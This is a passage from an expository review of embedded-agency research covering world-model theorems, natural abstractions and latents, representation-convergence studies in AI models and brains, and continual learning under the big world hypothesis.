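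Each of these agents learned a model from its experience and planned with it, and the researchers applied the method without using that model. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim that a capable model-free agent must also contain one depends on the proof.

The recovered model also leaves out some facts about causes. Suppose a lift's motor and its warning light always come on together. An agent that only has to pursue new goals needs to know that they go together, but not whether the motor switches on the light or the light's circuit starts the motor. That matters if the agent has to cope with changes to the building, because someone may disconnect the light. Richens and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt to conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to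 new goals.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half. At one half, it could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lift. Below one half, it has to favour the better arm whenever the difference is large enough.

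The guarantee is weaker for agents that sometimes choose at random. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never chooses at random. For a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.037, more than 36 times the probability itself.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. The goal about the lift covers a huge number of sequences, because the lift could come 40 times out of 50 in many different orders. A simpler goal could be met by only two sequences, such as the lift coming once or failing to come seven times in a row. If the lift comes with probability 0.2, seven failures in a row are slightly more likely than one success, at 21%, so a perfect robot would bet on the failures. Eight failures in a row have only a 17% chance,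 so if the goal required eight, the robot would bet on the success. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The result for agents that can't see everything is stranger. To do well at these goals, even a robot with no sensors has to know how often the lift comes, but it needs that knowledge only for its first move, raising an arm. After that, it can move and press buttons at random. The goals have no time limit, so it will eventually have called the lift 50 times, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If they referred to what the agent observes, a robot without sensors could perform perfectly and know nothing about lifts. A penalty for taking too long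 might also make the result false.

### What an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines an agent's goals in terms of observations. Each goal is a bet on whether a series of actions will lead to a certain kind of observation. The agent may choose at random, and it only has to do well on average over a collection of bets, which is closer to how people test real AI systems.

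An agent loses more by betting wrongly when the odds are more one-sided. If an outcome has an 80% chance, an agent that always bets against it wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, losing three quarters of the success it could have had. If the outcome has a 51% chance, always betting against it loses only about 4%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the one-sided bets right, but it may know nothing about the close ones.

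From this, Nayebi proves that a capable agent needs a memory that resembles a belief state. For example, the lift hums in half of all minutes when it works and never hums when it has stalled. In one case, the robot has heard a hum followed by a silent minute, so it can be sure that the lift works. In another, it has heard five silent minutes, and the probability that the lift has stalled is 0.89. The last minute was silent in both cases, so a robot that remembers only that minute has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret across the two is at least about 0.44. Any robot with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

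Bets of this kind show which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not by how much. Nayebi recovers the actual probabilities by offering the agent a choice between an outcome and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. An agent that prefers the outcome to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one presumably gives the outcome a probability between the two. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

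Even a perfect robot's choices can reveal what tends to happen when it calls the lift or takes the ramp, but not, in general, whether the lift would have come on a particular morning when it took the ramp.

Nayebi also proves that two agents' memories divide up past experience in exactly the same way if both agents come arbitrarily close to perfect on the same one-sided bets and neither remembers any distinction that those bets don't require. The agents may still label the parts differently. The second condition is strong, since an agent with spare memory has no reason to meet it. The result also depends on the choice of bets, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test. For example, if two robots' tasks never depend on the colour of a lamp, the robots could agree on everything else while only one of them keeps track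 of the colour.

### Modelling only the actions that work

An agent may also be good at some actions and very bad at others. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) handle this case using affordances, which are the actions that would have their intended result in a given state. For a robot arm, picking up a block is an affordance when the block is within reach and has nothing on top of it, but not when the block is across the room.

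A partial model covers only the affordances, the actions that work in a given situation. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably does well at long tasks made up of these actions must contain an accurate model of what they do. The result allows for failures that are rare and independent of each other. Suppose the tasks have a depth of up to 100, and the agent falls more than 0.1 short of the best possible chance of success on fewer than 1% of them. Then the probability that the recovered model is wrong about a transition by more than about 0.11 is below 1 in 2,000. The result doesn't require the model to be accurate where the agent's actions don't work.

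A partial model can also make planning much faster. If only one series of six actions solves a task and the agent has 20 actions to choose from at each step, random search takes 64 million attempts on average. With five affordances at each step, it takes 15,625. But if the agent has wrongly ruled out an action that the solution needs, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small chance of being chosen. For series of six actions, a version that adjusts this chance automatically needs at most about 41 times as many attempts as one that uses the best chance for each task.

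They tested the idea with a language model that planned for a simulated robot arm, which had to move coloured blocks close to each other. The planner with a full model used the language model to predict the result of any action. The planner with a partial model first used it to identify which actions were possible, then considered only those. With three blocks, the full-model planner found no solution within its limit of four simulations. The partial-model planner needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. When they supplied a correct list of possible actions instead, the robot finished in two steps.

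With five blocks, the robot earned an average reward of 1.56 using the partial model and 0.79 using the full one. With seven blocks, the rewards were 0.21 and −0.84. Each figure is an average over only four runs, and the results with seven blocks varied a lot. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, errors about which actions were possible still ruined the plans when there was little time to search. The experiments support using partial models in planning, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody tried to recover a model from the language model's choices.

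### What this means for an embedded agent

All of these theorems describe worlds much simpler than the one an embedded agent lives in. The theorems of Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, and Khetarpal and colleagues assume that an agent can always return to an earlier state and try again. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks can't do this, and a large world may never return to exactly the same state. The probabilities also stay fixed, whereas people who share a building with a robot may change their habits because of it. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be stricter in more realistic environments, but they haven't proved this.

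The theorems also don't show that an agent stores a model in any ordinary sense. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts for each, the experimenter could ask 102,000 questions like the one about the lift. An agent could pass by looking up each answer in a long list, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

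An agent with limited capacity has a reason to store something like the 2,000 probabilities that determine the answers, rather than the long list of answers itself. The list would take 102,000 bits, one for each answer, while the probabilities take only about 12,000 bits at the same precision. This efficiency argument is not a proof, so researchers have to examine a trained network's internal activity to learn what it stores.

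For a small agent, the theorems are most useful for showing what it can't do. If competence at every deep goal requires an accurate model of every transition, an agent with no room for such a model must do badly at some of those goals. A robot in a building with 40 doors that open and shut independently can model each door separately. If it has room to model just 30, it can be competent at any goal that depends only on those doors, but it will fail at some goals that depend on the other ten.

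## Whether different agents arrive at the same high-level objects

A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. An agent can predict whether a sealed bottle will burst in a fire without these numbers. The pressure rises in proportion to the temperature above absolute zero, so heating the air from 20 °C to 313 °C doubles the pressure. But the temperature isn't enough to predict whether a molecule will fit through a tiny pore in a membrane, which requires a model with molecules in it.

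A small agent therefore needs several models of the same world at different levels of detail. It mostly uses the coarse ones because it lacks the capacity to use a fine one everywhere. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard probability theory does not adequately explain when such an agent should switch to a finer model or what it should do when models at two levels contradict each other.

### Switching levels and settling disagreements

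In principle, an agent should switch to the finer model when the improvement in its decision would justify the extra computing. But the coarse model may not show when that is. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, treats molecules as points that take up no room. It is accurate to within 1% for air at everyday pressures. But when nitrogen is compressed to 1,000 atmospheres at 0 °C, the molecules fill much of the space, and the real pressure is about twice what the law predicts. The law doesn't include this limit, but an agent can learn it from earlier errors or by checking the law against the molecular model in advance. An agent that has only handled gas at everyday pressures may make a serious error without any warning.

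Demski and Garrabrant note that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since coarse models are approximations anyway, or may mean that one of the models needs revising. The 1% error in the gas law is harmless for most purposes, but the error at 1,000 atmospheres is large enough to require a better law. Sometimes the finer model is wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated from the motion of molecules how much heat it should take to warm a sealed container of nitrogen, and their answer was about 40% too high. The measurements were right, and it took quantum mechanics to correct the theory. An agent therefore can't settle every disagreement by trusting the finer model. It faces a harder problem, called an ontological crisis, when the better model doesn't include something the agent values.

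### Does embedded agency reduce to abstraction?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth claims that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. An agent with a simplified model needs to know which questions it can still answer using that model. Wentworth regards many of the other problems as harder versions of this one. To compare actions, an agent needs a simplified model that still shows what each action would cause, and it has to find itself in that model. To improve itself, it has to carry its goals over from an old model to a new one. To help a person, it has to identify that person in a world made of atoms. Wentworth expects a theory of ordinary simplified models to suggest how to handle the self-referential ones, such as a traffic map that changes the traffic it shows.

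Abram Demski agrees with Wentworth that abstraction is worth studying but disagrees about priorities. Wentworth starts with an agent that takes in information once and makes one decision, whereas Demski thinks learning and changing over time are central to being an embedded agent. Wentworth replies that people recognised cats as having goals long before anyone understood the evolution that produced cats.

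A theory of good abstractions might also be little use to an agent that lacks the resources to find them. In games with hidden information, finding a nearly optimal simplification typically takes at least as much work as solving the full game. Ho and colleagues' maze planner had the same difficulty.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Nayebi's proof that two agents' memories can match covers only agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns agents that may have much less in common. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth splits it into three claims:

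- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

For the bottle of air, the first claim is that a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, contain everything about the molecules that affects the rest of the room. This could be true even if other minds had no use for those numbers. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* commented that learning algorithms can have different biases from people. For example, a neural network can misidentify an image after a change too small for a person to notice.

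A later review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. Evidence that two AI systems both recognise cars would support the first hypothesis but wouldn't show that the mathematics is right.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations, but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a kind of latent that an agent can be sure of translating into another agent's terms. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

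$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once an agent knows the latent, learning about one part doesn't help it predict the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, a thermometer in either half of the container gives the same reading. Once an agent knows that reading, learning the exact motions of molecules on the left barely helps it predict those on the right. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

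A biased coin is a simpler case. Suppose its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent tosses it 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 tosses and $X_2$ the last 500. Before the first toss, the agent expects 250 heads in the second half. If the first half contains 350 heads, it expects about 350 in the second half too, so the halves carry information about each other. But if the agent had known from the start that the probability of heads was 0.7, the first half would not have changed its forecast for the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

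A coin's bias meets the redundancy condition only approximately. Suppose 1,000 tosses are split into two halves. The share of heads in 500 tosses is usually within 0.04 of the true bias, so either half is enough to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from 0.8, but not from 0.701. A single toss gives little information about the bias, so the agent has to group the tosses. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large groups for this reason, and because their error bounds grow with the number of parts.

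### Translating between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same coin, with different latents. The translation theorem makes these assumptions:

- They agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each agent's latent meets the mediation condition.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

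Either half of the tosses is enough to work out a natural latent, so it consists entirely of information that the halves share. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, or the halves would not be independent once he knew it. His latent must therefore determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob's latent could be a complete record of the first half, which meets the mediation condition because someone who already knows the first half can't learn anything more about it from the second. It could also be a complete record of the second half. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, either half alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

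The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

This bound holds even if Alice's latent doesn't meet the mediation condition. Suppose she records only which side came up more often in the first batch of tosses, while Bob's latent is the bias. With two batches of 1,000 tosses, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's record, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Bob's latent therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. With two batches of 500, the same calculation gives about 0.08 and 0.16 bits.

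Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that accounts for everything the parts share. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. The intuition applies to an agent that has to predict one part from another, but many agents need less information. Someone who only bets on which side of a biased coin will come up more often doesn't need to remember whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.9.

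Small agents may also not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they may simplify the same world in different ways and so make different predictions. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that the theory derives shared concepts from prior agreement about a few observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Agents with different senses may have no such observables in common. Although the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words correspond.

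*Condensation and Relevance* makes the same point about condensation, a related theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025. *A Summary of Condensation* says the theory also gives conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same latents. The theory includes something like a library's card catalogue, which lists the latents needed for each question, so what counts as relevant depends on the questions an agent starts with.

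### Tests on AI models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and an input's nearest neighbours are the inputs with the most similar lists. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

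The overlap was small, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The score fell to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million images. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

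The overlap falls because a larger collection contains closer neighbours, and the two models pick out different ones. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles. Among 15 million, the vision model's neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable at every size. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues measured language models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend that Huh and colleagues reported also levelled off in newer models.

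In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can also look more alike by chance, because their lists of numbers are longer and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They shuffled the captions to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce, then corrected for it. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and a measure of the overall pattern of similarities from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

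*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Its test links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove or reverse a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the measure of overall structure kept its trend. They conclude that the studies disagree largely because their tests require different kinds of agreement, and that convergence on overall structure remains an open question.

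These results moderately support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Networks with very different inputs seem to find many of the same broad categories, and the hypothesis doesn't require them to agree on every detail. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that similar patterns may be spurious correlations, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. Most of the tests used networks that label images or predict text, but an agent needs models that predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence among such models remains largely unexplored.

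### Comparisons with human brains

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared more than 600 AI models with recordings of human brain activity. Models that performed better also resembled the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that the vision models most similar to the brain were also the most similar to one another. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier study with the same pattern. These results could arise because capable systems are approaching a common solution, or because engineers trained them all on material made by and for people.

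In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested whether one person's representations can be translated into another's without examples of which ones correspond. They used brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained a program to turn a scan into a list of numbers that stayed similar whenever the person saw the same photograph again. This gave each person a cloud of points, one for each photograph. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's cloud with another's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen.

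To check the result, they used 515 photographs that everyone had seen. After the rotation, the closest point in the other person's cloud belonged to the same photograph 78% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% by chance. A rotation can't stretch or bend a cloud, so the clouds must already have had similar shapes. This is stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a count of neighbours, but it comes from members of one species with similar eyes, looking at the same kind of photograph.

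### The view that objects depend on the agent

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems share representations only where they face similar demands. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can perceive and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but can't see red. The paper extends the idea to goals, bodies and energy supplies, and to the architecture and training of AI systems. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours learn different features, and neither has a better model of the world.

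On this view, AI models resemble one another and the human brain because they share a human Umwelt. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the categories that the models learn from. Models and people still differ systematically. For example, many vision models recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues say that if convergence were universal, such differences would be random errors, but many differences between species are useful adaptations.

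This is a good argument against the claim that existing minds all share one set of objects. It is weaker against the Platonic hypothesis, which describes the limit of increasing capacity and data, because a bee is far from that limit. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't end up with human representations, but nobody has tested this. An embedded agent never reaches the limit, so what agents of a given size have in common matters more.

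Both views predict that a bat and a person will represent walls, because sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few such representations may be universal, and explain them as overlaps between Umwelten. Deciding between the two views requires cases where agents differ in what they can sense or what they need.

One test would be to train networks on echoes or smells, for tasks that suit a bat or a dog, and then give them more capacity and data. If there is one best way to represent the world, their representations should become more like those of networks trained on photographs. If representations depend on the Umwelt, theirs should stay in a separate cluster. Researchers would have to compare both broad categories and fine detail, since the image and text models agreed only on the broad categories.

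Another test would keep the senses the same and change only the goal. With 6 bits, the delivery robot in the lobby leaves out the paper cup, whereas a cleaning robot with the same penalties in reverse order would leave out the visitor. With 13 bits, both robots would represent all four objects, but the delivery robot would give the visitor 5 bits and the cleaning robot only 1. If real agents behave like this, extra capacity will make their lists of objects more alike, but their goals will still determine how much detail each object gets.

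## Why an agent with limited memory has to keep learning

A delivery robot that uses its 6 bits to record the visitor, the trolley and the chair in the lobby needs those bits for other things in the next room. If it could store the whole building and nothing there ever moved, it could learn every position once and never revise its model. The big world hypothesis, which the AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, implies that real agents are seldom in this position. A University of Edinburgh lecture quotes their claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarises an earlier talk in which Javed argued that such an agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. The best use of a small memory is then what researchers call tracking, which means continually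 updating the model to fit what matters now instead of settling on a final answer.

### Storing one slope of a curve

Suppose a learner moves along a wavy line in small steps and has to predict its height after the next step. It can see its current height and store one number, the change in height it expects per step. After each step, it corrects that number by the amount its prediction was wrong. On the curve $h = \sin x$, with steps of 0.1, its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01.

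A learner that has to keep one slope forever does best with a slope of zero, because the curve falls as much as it rises. Its predictions are then wrong by up to 0.1. If it instead keeps the slope it found where the curve was rising fastest, its predictions are wrong by 0.2 where the curve is falling fastest.

A fixed world can look to a small agent as if it is changing. The curve in this example never changes, but the learner has to keep revising its model because the model fits only a small piece of the curve at a time.

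A little more memory makes this revision unnecessary. A learner that also remembers its previous height can use the rule $h_{t+1} = 1.99\,h_t - h_{t-1}$, which is almost exactly right everywhere on the curve. Whether an agent has to keep learning therefore depends on whether the world has a regularity that fits in its memory. A mountain path has no such regularity, so a learner with more memory could store a longer stretch of the path but would still have to keep replacing old stretches with new ones unless it had room for the whole path.

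### Can a large enough model stop learning?

In a 2024 lecture at McGill University, Sutton asks whether researchers handicap themselves by designing for small agents, and whether this goes against the "bitter lesson", his earlier claim that general methods which exploit growing computing power win in the long run. On the opposing view, a large enough network with enough training data will find the equivalent of the rule for the wave and can then stop learning.

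Experiments with larger models give this view some support. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that world models improve with size according to the same kind of power law as language models. Under a power law, an agent's shortfall is proportional to $1/c^k$, where $c$ is its capacity and $k$ is a constant. Halving the shortfall takes twice the capacity if $k$ is 1, but about 1,000 times the capacity if $k$ is 0.1.

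Those who believe in a big world can also cite these power laws, because making a model larger would no longer help if it had already captured everything there was to learn. Pearce and colleagues also study training on fixed recordings, which can show how good a fixed solution becomes but not how long it stays good.

The two sides disagree most about whether to use limited computing power for a larger model or for more frequent updates to a smaller one. Javed favours algorithms that learn continually with little computation, and argues that methods that work well when a network has spare capacity can fail when it doesn't. The lecture at Edinburgh also describes a theorem by Shi Dong and colleagues about a small agent that uses a version of Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions directly. This agent falls short of the best unlimited agent only by an amount that depends on the small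 agent's size and the world's complexity.

### A limit on what the agent remembers

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the big world hypothesis into mathematical form. Let $H_t$ be everything the agent has observed up to time $t$, and let $U_t$ be its internal state, which it computes from its previous state and its latest observation. The agent's capacity is a limit on the mutual information between the two:

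$$I(H_t;\,U_t) \;\le\; c$$

The agent has to predict its next observation. Its error is the average amount of information it loses by predicting from $U_t$ instead of from the full history. Kumar and colleagues prove that this error has exactly two parts:

- Forgetting is information about the future that was in the agent's previous state but is missing from both its new state and its latest observation.
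- Implasticity is information about the future that was in an observation but that the agent failed to take in.

Both definitions concern the future, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting what will never matter again. Kumar and colleagues criticise the usual tests of continual learning for rewarding agents that remember everything and for changing in abrupt, artificial ways. One common test, for example, uses images of handwritten digits and scrambles the pixels in a new way at fixed intervals.

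*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that must trade one kind of error for the other. The agent gets noisy readings of a quantity that drifts around an average. After each reading, it moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards that reading, and can store the result only roughly. The agent forgets too much of what it learned from earlier readings if the fraction is large, and learns too little from new ones if it is small.

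The best fraction depends on how fast the quantity drifts. Suppose the noise in the readings is half as large as the quantity's typical distance from its average. If the quantity keeps, on average, 90% of its distance from one step to the next, the agent should move its estimate about 59% of the way to each reading. If it keeps 99%, the agent should move only about 25% of the way. The best fraction shrinks towards zero as the drift does, so an agent could eventually stop learning about something that never changed. A smaller memory makes the estimate worse but doesn't change the best fraction.

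Kumar and colleagues call a world non-stationary for a particular agent if new observations never stop telling that agent something about the future that its state lacks:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\; I(X_{t+1};\,X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) \;>\; 0$$

Here $X_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $X_{t+2:\infty}$ is everything after it. An agent that freezes its state in such a world loses this information at every step through implasticity. The condition can hold even if an agent with unlimited memory would have nothing left to learn.

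Limited memory alone does not guarantee that the best agent keeps learning. Kumar and colleagues point out that if all parts of the past are equally informative about the future, replacing old information with new is no better than ignoring the new. A coin with a fixed bias is close to this case. A learner that can store the bias only to the nearest hundredth may as well stop learning once it has found the right hundredth.

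They therefore propose two requirements for an artificial world that could test continual learning. First, the lowest error an agent can achieve should fall as a power law in its capacity, so that more capacity always brings a substantial improvement. Second, the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

One experiment used Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, but on an infinite row the rule can carry out any computation. The experiment used a ring of 32 cells. A neural network saw 16 adjacent cells and had to predict their values up to 16 steps ahead. Influence travels one cell per step, so the hidden cells can affect only the two visible cells at the ends after one step, but all 16 after eight steps.

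For the longer predictions, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error. Some networks gradually lost the ability to learn unless the training method kept pulling their weights back towards their starting values. But an agent with enough memory could learn this world completely, because a ring of 32 cells has about 4.3 billion states and the experimenters restarted it every 100 steps.

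A small memory can also change how an agent should reason. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, the economist Leung calls a problem a small world if it has far fewer possible states than the learner's memory can distinguish, and a big world otherwise. (Savage used "small world" differently, to mean a simplified decision.) The best way to learn is almost Bayesian in Leung's small worlds but quite different in big ones, where it can include habits that psychologists usually count as errors, such as lasting overconfidence or ignoring correlations between pieces of evidence.

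### An agent inside a universal computer

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit like $c$ comes from the researcher rather than the world. Such a limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and it reduces the benefit of scaling up an agent's capacity, even though such scaling has been a major source of progress in machine learning. The paper instead places the agent inside an environment that is itself a universal computer, so the agent remains a finite part of something larger however much it grows.

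One such environment is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so some finite pattern could be an agent. Some of its cells would hold its internal state, others would take in observations, and others would act on the rest of the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is in the same position as an agent in a POMDP, an environment whose full state the agent can't see.

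The agent's cells limit its capacity. If ten binary cells make up its internal state, it has at most 1,024 states. Without outside input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't count past 1,024. It may also be slower than its world, because the grid may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program.

The further ahead the agent looks, the more of the grid a cell's value depends on. A cell's value one step from now depends on a square of 9 cells. Two steps ahead it depends on 25 cells, and 100 steps ahead on 40,401. Far enough ahead, it depends on more cells than the agent contains.

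#### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted an objective that would require such an agent to keep adapting. They use algorithmic complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's behaviour is its sequence of observations and actions, and its interactivity is the amount by which knowing its past behaviour shortens the description of its future behaviour:

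$$\text{interactivity} \;=\; K(\text{future}) \;-\; K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

If an agent presses one of two buttons 1,000 times and always chooses the same one, a very short program describes its future, so its interactivity is close to zero. If it chooses at random, describing its future takes about 1,000 bits whether or not we know its past, so its interactivity is also close to zero. To have high interactivity, an agent needs behaviour that is complex but predictable from what it did before.

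They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha\,C - O(1) \;<\; \text{highest interactivity} \;\le\; C + O(1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1, and $O(1)$ stands for an amount that doesn't depend on the agent. The upper limit holds because an agent can't produce behaviour much more complex than itself. The proof of the lower limit uses an agent that stores its history in part of its memory and uses the rest to search possible futures for the one with the best score.

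This objective doesn't always require learning in the ordinary sense. Suppose an agent has memorised a random series of 1,000 button presses and plays it over and over. The next 1,000 presses take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only a few bits given the agent's past, so its interactivity is close to the most its memory allows. Lewandowski and colleagues say that an agent of this general kind has stopped learning only when its internal state stops changing. By that criterion, this agent hasn't stopped learning, because its state changes as it keeps its place in the series.

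#### Why an agent that seeks interactivity can't stop

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. They compare a frozen copy of this predictor with a copy that continues to learn, and the agent's score is the difference between their squared errors:

$$\sum_{k} \Big( \delta_{k,\,\text{frozen}}^2 \;-\; \delta_{k,\,\text{learning}}^2 \Big)$$

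The main theorem is that an agent trying to maximise this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, it is identical to its frozen copy and the score is zero. If its policy stops changing, its behaviour settles into a fixed pattern. The predictor can then learn the pattern completely, after which further learning gives it no advantage over the frozen copy.

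The argument about the policy works only if the pattern is simple enough for the predictor to learn. The slope learner never fully learns its curve, even though the curve never changes, and it would always do better than a copy of itself that had stopped learning.

The theorem also depends on the choice of objective. This score directly measures the benefit of learning, so an agent can't maximise it without learning. By contrast, a robot that only has to find the shortest route through an unchanging building can stop learning once it knows the route. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, but haven't proved, that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns reward. If so, the score measures something useful even for agents with ordinary goals.

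#### Linear and nonlinear networks

To test learning methods, Lewandowski and colleagues built a task with no outside world. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next action. A linear predictor learns to forecast these actions, and the agent's policy learns to produce actions that the predictor can forecast only while it keeps learning.

The experiments compared deep linear policy networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, with ReLU networks, which also set negative numbers to zero between layers and can therefore represent far more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, but the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed.

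The linear policy learned to produce a wave whose shape kept changing. Like the slope learner's curve, this wave was easy to predict a short way ahead with a fixed linear rule, but continuing to predict it meant revising the rule. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped a little and making it deeper helped a lot. Since stacked linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer could, the extra depth must have helped by changing how the network learned.

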